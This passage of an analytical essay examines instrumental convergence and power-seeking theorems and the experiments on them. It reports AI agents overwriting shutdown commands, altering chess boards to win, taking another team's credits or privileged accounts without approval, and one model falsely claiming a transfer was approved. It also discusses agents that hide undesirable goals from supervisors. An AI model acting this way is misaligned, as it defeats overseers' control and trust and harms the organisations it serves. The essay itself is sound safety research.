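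When Farrell and Newman wrote, most of the recent responses were still plans. They expect existing networks to last for some time, because a new one is little use until many banks move to it together. In the toll formula, k may stay large for years, but each use of the chokepoint makes reducing k more worthwhile.

### When other people respond

In a one-agent model, an action taken in a given state always has the same chance of success, whoever else is involved. This works for a vending machine, but people also respond to what they think the agent can do and wants to do.

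Suppose a buyer would pay up to $10,000 for a car, and the seller would accept as little as $5,000. If the buyer can prove that he can't pay more than $5,000, he gets the car for that price. He does better because he has fewer options. The free-disposal argument fails here, as it does when sellers charge richer buyers more.

A deeper problem is that the theorems hold the map fixed while they vary the agent's goal, but other people's responses to that goal can change the map. Voters and employers prefer candidates whose goals they like. If an office is open only to agents that want good A, agents with other goals can't reach it, so their map is different.

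An agent can avoid this by hiding what it wants. People who met Cosimo found him almost impossible to read, and Padgett and Ansell argue that this let supporters with conflicting interests interpret him in their own ways. The assumption of a fixed map is more realistic for an agent that can keep its goals secret.

Other people can also withdraw access. Suppose an office gives an agent the use of nine goods, but at each step there is a 5% chance that it loses the office for good and ends up with a single good it didn't choose. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and q for the chance of losing the office,

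POWER of the office = 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − γ)(1 − q) / (1 − γ(1 − q))

The office's POWER is 0.76 at a discount rate of 0.9 and 0.56 at 0.99. As the rate approaches 1, it falls to 0.5, the same as owning good A. If nobody could take the office away, its POWER would be 0.9 at every rate. A patient agent therefore gains little from temporary access unless it can exchange that access for something lasting or stop others from withdrawing it.

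### Two agents on one grid

POWER is harder to define for two agents because how well one can do depends on what the other does, and several combinations of policies may be stable. Edouard Harris avoided this problem by having the agents learn in turn. A "human" first learns its best policy while an "AI" moves at random. The human's policy then stays fixed while the AI learns the best response to it. This setup represents an AI that learns far faster than people do. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) continues the experiments with larger environments and physical interactions.

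In the basic experiment, the two agents move on a grid of nine squares. They can share a square, so neither can block the other. A state records both positions, which gives 81 states, and each agent has a reward for every state.

If the agents always have identical rewards, their POWER is identical too. The human has slightly more POWER when it is in a corner and the AI is in the centre (0.921) than when their places are reversed (0.914), because the AI makes better use of the central position to earn the reward they share.

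If the human's and the AI's rewards are unrelated, the human has less POWER when the AI is in the centre. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is about −0.5, so states that are good for one tend to be bad for the other. The correlation rises to zero only when the agents have the same reward function about 20% of the time. The 20% threshold depends on this way of mixing shared and unrelated goals.

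Each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions, so they compete even though they can't block each other. For instance, the human may like the centre only when the AI is in the top left corner. If each agent cared only about its own square, the other's position would make no difference to its POWER, and the correlation would be zero. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated goals can lead to competition when both agents care about the same things, but it doesn't show that any two agents would compete. The model is also less suitable for two agents of similar ability, because the human can't adapt to the AI.

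Turner's thesis argues informally that agents with badly specified goals would compete with people because resources are limited. This applies directly to an office that only one person can hold. But one person's power doesn't always reduce another's. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes a group of friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with whatever any of them suggested, so each of them has the power to bring about any choice of toppings. When people want different things and won't give way, one person has the power to get an outcome only if the others can't prevent it.

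### Three strengths of convergence

How far can we predict which positions agents will choose if we don't know their goals? Tarsney considers an agent with randomly generated goals and a choice between two positions. He calls a ranking of positions:

- weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower one;
- strictly convergent if it is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one;
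- absolutely convergent if it is practically certain to do so.

Each condition must hold for every distribution of goals that treats the outcomes alike, rules out no goals in advance, and practically never produces an agent indifferent between all outcomes.

Tarsney then compares four meanings of "more power", all of which refer to lotteries. A lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, such as a 70% chance of good B and a 30% chance of good C.

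| Position X gives more power than Y if | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and more | Strict |
| From any lottery that Y offers, X allows a small shift of the chances in any direction | Absolute |
| X offers more than a relabelled copy of what Y offers | Weak |
| X allows such shifts from every lottery in a relabelled copy of what Y offers | Strict |

Under absolute convergence, an agent is certain to prefer the more powerful position, so it will also accept some loss, or a small enough risk of a bad outcome, to get it. This applies to money and compute if they help with every goal, which Tarsney acknowledges is an idealisation.

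Relabelling weakens the result because the extra lottery may help only agents that would have chosen that side anyway. In Tarsney's example, going up gives a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. Going down offers the same lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, plus an extra lottery with a 2/3 chance of outcome 2. Agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 still go up, and those with the opposite preference go down. The extra lottery therefore changes no agent's choice, and the two choices are equally likely because the two groups are.

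### Money, compute or office

Many pairs of positions aren't ranked by any of these four relations. Tarsney proves that no other definition could fully solve this problem, because no ranking that covers every pair is even weakly convergent.

His proof uses two positions that we can think of as an office and a sum of money. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The office lets the agent veto one, and the other nine are then equally likely. The money lets the agent make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. We can add a third position, in which compute lets the agent search by drawing two outcomes at random, possibly the same one twice, and keeping whichever it prefers.

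The table shows how well three kinds of agent do on average. An easy-to-please agent values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1, while a hard-to-please agent values one at 1 and the rest at 0. The third kind, in the last column, has rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Position | Easy to please | Hard to please | Evenly spread rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office: veto one outcome | 1.000 | 0.111 | 0.545 |
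| Money: triple the odds of one outcome | 0.917 | 0.250 | 0.568 |
| Compute: keep the better of two outcomes | 0.990 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

Easy-to-please agents take the office because they need only avoid one disaster, while hard-to-please agents take the money. A population made up almost entirely of either kind can still treat all ten outcomes alike, since any outcome may be the one an agent hates or wants. Any ranking of the office and the money, including a tie, therefore fails for some population. The compute is also better than the money for one kind of agent and worse for the other.

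If rewards are spread evenly, about 89% of goals favour the money over the office, and the compute does best on average. These results depend on how strongly agents distinguish between outcomes, which we can't learn from the list of outcomes. Real positions also combine several of these abilities. An official may have both a budget and a veto, and money can buy compute.

### When near-absolute power is on offer

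The gaps matter less if one of the positions gives the agent control over almost everything. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better than that for any goal, and one that comes very close is almost as good.

In the example, suppose a fourth position gives the agent a 95% chance of any outcome it chooses, with the other nine sharing the remaining 5%. This position is worth 0.994 to the easy-to-please agent, 0.950 to the hard-to-please agent, and 0.886 on average if rewards are spread evenly. The easy-to-please agent still does better with the veto, but only by 0.006. The hard-to-please agent does 0.7 better with this position than with the money.

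Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world of many competitors. There, even the most powerful agents can't control everything, and seeking power brings risks and closes off other options, such as a quiet private life.

He leaves open how many agents would gamble on absolute power, because the answer depends on how goals are distributed. For the ten outcomes, we can calculate when each agent would gamble. Suppose an agent that does nothing has an equal chance of getting each outcome, while one that tries for absolute power gets its favourite outcome if it succeeds and its worst if it fails. The easy-to-please agent tries only if its chance of success is above 90%, while the hard-to-please agent tries if its chance is above 10%.

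With evenly spread rewards, the share of goals that favour trying changes quickly:

| Chance of success | Share of goals that favour trying |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 89% |
| 70% | 99.4% |

The penalty for failure matters as much as the chance of success. If a failed attempt left the agent where it started, trying would make sense for almost any goal, however unlikely success was.

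## Whether agents actually head for such states

The shares calculated so far describe what would be best for agents with given goals, not what any system has been observed to do. Two philosophers have argued that writers on AI risk are too quick to infer how agents will behave from what would be best given their goals.

### Having money and going after it

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad finds this jump in Bostrom's own definition, which begins with what would help an agent and ends with what agents are likely to pursue. He splits it into two claims and adds a third, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs:

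- Goal realization: certain things would raise the chance that an agent achieves its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

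This example doesn't contradict the power-seeking theorems. A reward function can represent scruples by giving a very low value to every state in which the agent has robbed a bank, and the theorems allow some goals to favour doing without the money. The example does count against using what most goals favour to predict what agents will do, since people with such scruples are not rare. It also depends on Thorstad being able to earn a salary, which means he gives up little by not robbing the bank. An agent that can't finish its work by any permitted route is a harder case.

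Gallow makes a similar distinction in *Instrumental Divergence*. He says a billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail. He adds that if "power" means being able to achieve one's ends at no cost, then it is useful by definition, as are free birthday candles.

Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligent agent would need much less effort to get resources. He answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about its desires. His answer is only partly convincing. The agent that values good A at 0.6 and good B at 0.9 works for the coin only at discount rates above two thirds. If it were less skilled and needed ten steps to earn the coin, the rate would have to be above 0.96. Skill therefore reduces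 the drawback of delay for any agent that wants something the coin buys, but not the drawback of breaking a promise for an agent that cares about promises.

Even the claim about usefulness needs a baseline for comparison. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to promote a goal. On the map with gardens, for instance, holding the coin makes getting good G more likely than owning good A would, but no more likely than staying at the start would.

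### Gallow's random agent

Gallow then asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. He gives each possible world a number for how much Sia would like it. He draws each number independently at random, from distributions that are all symmetric around the same average.

If Sia faces a single choice between two options, her desires are equally likely to favour either one, whatever the options are. This is true even if one option is to acquire a fortune, as long as no further choices follow.

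With three or more options, a slight bias appears. Suppose the numbers come from a normal distribution. Then

spread of an option's value ∝ √(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of the worlds the option might lead to. An option with one certain result has the widest spread, because nothing averages out. If Sia can have one good for certain, a coin toss between two others, or a die roll among six more, her desires favour the certain good in 39% of cases, the coin toss in 33% and the die roll in 28%. The certain good is also the likeliest to be the worst of the three. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or technology generally leaves less to chance, so this bias doesn't help Bostrom's argument much.

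A larger bias appears when some options lead to further choices. In one of Gallow's cases, a different prize is on offer each day, and the game ends when Sia takes one. With ten prizes, nine tenths of her possible desires favour letting the first one go. This case works the same way as the coin example, so Gallow accepts the hub effect. But he denies that it amounts to seeking resources or survival, because an option can lead to more choices without making Sia safer or richer. Getting rid of people might leave her with fewer choices, since other agents force many decisions on us.

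Gallow's most striking case is Russian roulette. Suppose Sia can stay safe or play one round, with a one-in-six chance of dying. In his model, half of all desires favour playing. If she can play a second round after surviving the first, and the numbers are again normally distributed, the share that favours playing the first round rises to about 64%.

The result looks odd because Sia is as likely to value being dead after one round as being alive after it. It also depends on Gallow's description of the worlds, which includes what Sia chose, so two options never lead to the same world. He includes the choice because an agent that wants to calculate digits of π may not want to stop to seize resources. But this has the same effect as adding a log to the map. An agent may now care whether it was ever rich, so the free-disposal argument no longer guarantees that having money is harmless.

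The best reply to Gallow is that his even odds, like the nine-to-one majority for the coin, depend on a particular population of goals. If most goals concern only what the agent ends up with, not how it got there, money that buys more outcomes helps achieve more of them. Gallow acknowledges the wider problem, setting aside the possibility that training an agent for a task makes it more likely to want that task, and concludes that we need empirical work on what future systems will want.

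An agent might also dislike seeking power, regardless of its other goals. Tarsney replies in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it. But developers try to train agents to dislike seeking power, so complete ignorance is the wrong starting point for the agents they build.

The remaining bias Gallow identifies is towards keeping one's present desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the principle behind this bias, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

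### Agents that don't choose optimally

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replace the assumption of optimal policies with a weaker one, retargetability. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the reward for each state, can redirect the agent from one kind of outcome to another.

The exact condition compares a smaller and a larger set of outcomes. It requires n ways of rearranging the settings, each of which turns any setting that leads to the smaller set into one that leads to the larger set. No two of these rearrangements may ever produce the same result. Then, within every orbit,

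settings that lead to the larger set ≥ n × settings that lead to the smaller set

In the coin example, one can swap A's reward with that of any of the nine other goods, so n is 9 for a patient optimal agent. A learner that tries only A, B and C and then settles on the best of the three often chooses far from optimally, because it may have missed its favourite. Two swaps still redirect it, so n is 2, and two thirds of settings lead it to work. If the learner never discovers the coin, it takes A under every setting and the theorem doesn't apply.

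Turner and Tadepalli use the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player has to cross deadly rooms to collect treasure. Suppose a goal assigns a number to each screen the agent could see after 1,000 steps. The agent can reach vastly more screens by leaving the first room than by staying, so leaving scores higher under nearly all rearrangements of the numbers.

The majority shrinks if rewards depend only on the items the agent holds. There are four kinds of items, so only four rewards can be rearranged. For an algorithm that can explore the first few rooms, Turner and Tadepalli swap only the rewards for a key and a sword. This guarantees only that at least as many settings favour leaving as favour staying. The enormous majority came from goals that treat every screen as different, so it depends on how the states are listed, as in the bicycle example.

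Turner and Tadepalli also report that DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever the rewards for the items, so changing those rewards can't redirect its behaviour. They expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable, partly because people want systems they can direct to many tasks.

Retargetability is also a very broad condition. A program that picks one of the ten goods at random and then fetches it has to earn the coin nine times out of ten, even if it ignores every reward. We couldn't tell from a 90% rate whether an agent was pursuing its assigned goal. To find out, we would have to change the goal and see whether the agent changed its route.

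### Goals that come from training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider where an agent's goal comes from. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's actions during training were optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin at the end of each level, so the set includes both getting the coin and reaching the end. When the coin is somewhere else during testing, the agent ignores it and runs to the end.

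Krakovna and Kramar then place a trained agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or carry on. Let n be the number of states beyond this point that it can reach and keep returning to. For a patient enough agent,

share of training-compatible goals that favour avoiding shutdown ≥ n/(n + 1)

With nine such states, the share is at least 9/10. As in the earlier theorems, the proof swaps rewards, here between shutdown and one of the nine states. Because the agent never visited any of these states during training, the goal after the swap fits the training as well as the original goal did.

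They list six assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- This goal is a random pick from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high.
- The agent can't reach any state from its training once it is in the new situation.

The result depends mostly on the random pick and the complete break with training. Together they mean that training has no influence on how the agent ranks the new states, so the old majority returns. CoinRun itself gives a reason for doubt, because the agent there carried over a simple habit that had worked before rather than acquiring arbitrary preferences among unfamiliar screens.

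The condition on rewards matters too. In this model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the others repeatedly. Suppose it can go directly to any of nine other states and stay there, with a discount rate of 0.9. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown is best for about one goal in ten billion. If we subtract 1 from every reward, making them all negative, shutdown is best for 65% of goals, even though the ranking of the states is unchanged.

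The theorem is about shutdown, but the same swap could work for a resource the agent had never encountered in training. Money is a poor candidate because language models read about it throughout training, and what they learn will affect how they treat it.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that such theorems assume almost nothing about designers, even though we want to know what designers' choices will lead to. He also objects that they combine agents clever enough to overpower humanity with very simple models of how those agents think. The first objection still applies to all the theorems, but Turner and Tadepalli's result partly answers the second, since it covers any retargetable way of making decisions.

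Training may also lead an agent to value a means for its own sake. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value collecting keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent that often needed money to earn rewards during training could likewise come to value money, and would then pursue it even where there was nothing to buy.

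Thorstad doubts that capable language models will make mistakes of this kind on a catastrophic scale. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason not to rely on such answers. A system with undesirable goals would behave well for as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high rewards, so training would reinforce the undesirable goals behind it. This was speculation about future systems. A simpler problem with Thorstad's test is that what a model says it would do may differ from what it does when it has working tools and an unfinished task.

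### Early experiments

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023) was an early attempt to measure such behaviour on a large scale. It scores agents in 134 text adventure games on the power they gain, the harm they do and their success in the game. Each game has its own world and objectives, so the benchmark doesn't show whether agents with different goals would seek the same things in one world. The games are also stories written by people, and an agent trained on human fiction may seek power in them because characters usually do.

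In later experiments, language models had tools. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one in which agents had to play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Some occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially if the prompt said they couldn't win by normal play. Access to the board gave them another way to win. But winning was always the goal, so the experiment is evidence about only one goal.

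In another experiment, models were solving maths problems when they received an instruction to shut themselves down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that a follow-up analysis traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the wording of the prompt. It also cites a 2026 study by Hopman and colleagues, which tested self-preservation and resource acquisition in realistic scenarios. Agents rarely schemed, but they did so much more often when snippets encouraging them to act independently were added to the prompt.

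*PropensityBench* (2025) uses resources and authority as sources of pressure. One of its scales raises the formal authority at stake from less than 5% of an organisation to 99.9%. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that models often chose high-risk tools under the benchmark's various kinds of pressure. The benchmark can show how far models will go when a prompt offers power. It is less suited to testing whether they would seek power as a means to another goal, because a model may infer from the prompt that the scenario is about power.

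### Credits, accounts and blocked routes

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid several of these problems. Ten models worked as assistants in simulated company computer systems that had working tools, policy documents and logs. The seven tasks each had an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt didn't mention.

In the budget task, a team is short of credits for its cloud services, and the agent has to keep the provider from slowing those services down. It can reduce the services and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval. In the compute task, the agent has to submit a GPU training job before a deadline, using either its own account or a more privileged one that nobody assigned to it. In other tasks, the shortcut is to override maintenance controls or to keep a virtual machine running past its planned shutdown.

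The researchers ran each task in eight versions, three times per model, for 1,680 runs. Agents used the shortcut in 86 of them (5.1%). The table shows how these runs divide among the versions.

| Version of the tasks | Is the shortcut allowed? | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 4 |
| Someone is monitoring the agent | No | 6 |
| The policy is vague | Unclear | 14 |
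| The stakes are critical | No | 4 |
| Critical stakes, described as existential | No | 3 |
| The shortcut is allowed and useful | Yes | 17 |
| The shortcut is allowed but useless | Yes | 1 |
| The official procedure is blocked | No | 37 |

In the ordinary version of the task, agents can finish without the shortcut, and they use it in only 2% of runs. Blocking the official procedure makes the shortcut a bottleneck for finishing, and its use rises to 18%. The increase fits the theory, but an agent that cared only about finishing would have used the shortcut in all 210 blocked runs. In one of those runs, GLM-5.1 took the 500 credits it lacked from another team, noting that the finance department would sort it out afterwards. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

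Comparing the two versions that allow the shortcut gives the best evidence that agents choose it because it is useful. Making it useless reduced its use from 17 runs to one. If the agents had valued extra credits or privileges in themselves, they would have had a reason to take them in both versions. Stressing that success was critical made no difference.

The rate of shortcut use also varied widely by model and task. Gemini 3 Flash used the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Three tasks, including the budget task, accounted for 73 of the 86 cases. The other four, including the compute task, produced only 13 cases in 960 runs. These were leading models in May 2026, but companies have since released more capable ones, so the rates may already be out of date.

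The researchers checked the records of all 86 runs in which the scoring had found a shortcut, and confirmed that the agent used it to complete the task in 83. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or a document that set out the limits. Some of those policies allowed the shortcut. But in a run with a vague policy, Gemini 3 Flash made an unauthorised transfer and then said the finance department had approved it. A model's ability to explain why something is wrong, as GPT-4o did for Thorstad, is therefore weak evidence that it won't do it when other routes fail.

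The result changed easily in a smaller follow-up. The researchers repeated the blocked version of the three tasks with the highest rates, using only the two Gemini models, and found the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the agent of the policy, stating the limits in the prompt, and giving the agent an approved way to report that it was stuck each cut this to 4 of 18. The approved way to report gave the agent another option but left the shortcut as useful as before, which suggests that some agents had taken the shortcut because they had no acceptable way to stop.

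The experiment doesn't test whether the resource is useful for many goals, because each environment has only one goal. In the budget task, the credits' only use is to cover the shortfall, so they resemble the licence for good J more than the coin. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their results don't establish convergence across final goals.

Imitation could also explain this pattern. Human employees bend rules when the official procedure fails and ignore shortcuts that don't help, so a model that copied them would behave in much the same way. The researchers found clear remarks treating the task as a test in only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts, though a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

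### How to test the hub claim directly

A direct test would give agents in one environment many different goals, then change what the resource can do. The environment could be the coin example, built as a working online shop. The experimenters could draw 200 goals at random, each a different ranking of the ten goods, and give each goal to a fresh copy of the same agent. The table shows what to expect if earning the coin takes a little time and the agents are patient.

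| What the coin can do | Agents that use it only as a means | Agents that want coins for their own sake |
|---|---|---|
| It is the only way to get B to J | 90% earn it | 100% earn it |
| It buys B to J, but they are also available directly | 0% | 100% |
| It buys only J, and the others are available directly | 10% | 100% |
| It buys nothing, and only A is available | 0% | 100% |

The last three versions matter most, because the two kinds of agent behave almost alike in the first. The second version removes the bottleneck but keeps the coin as a hub. If many agents still earned the coin in that version, that would be evidence against the explanation that they earn it because they need it to reach their goals.

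To check for imitation, the experimenters could call the coin a "grey token" in half of the runs and use the word "money" for something useless. An agent that copies what people do with money would then seek the useless item, while one that plans would seek the token because it buys the goods. The same design would work with computing credits or an administrator's password in place of the coin.

The test also needs more than one way of listing the states. For example, good A could again be a bicycle, with either one entry in the shop's records or 81. For each list, the experimenters would draw one set of goals that rank kinds of goods and another that give every entry an independent value. The choice of list should make no difference to the first set. With the second set, the share of agents that earn the coin should drop from 90% with the short list to 10% with the long one. Agents that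 learn by trial and error would need separate training on each list, because a longer list may change what they discover.

The number of goals tested matters more here than the number of runs, because a thousand runs with one goal provide almost no evidence about most other goals. If agents head for such states under 90% of goals, a test of 200 independent goals has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

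Experimenters could test the theorems with random goals, but to predict how agents will behave at work, they would also need goals drawn from the jobs people actually give agents. They should repeat both versions with a rule against earning the coin, since most agents in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' blocked tasks stopped short of the goal when the only way to reach it was forbidden.
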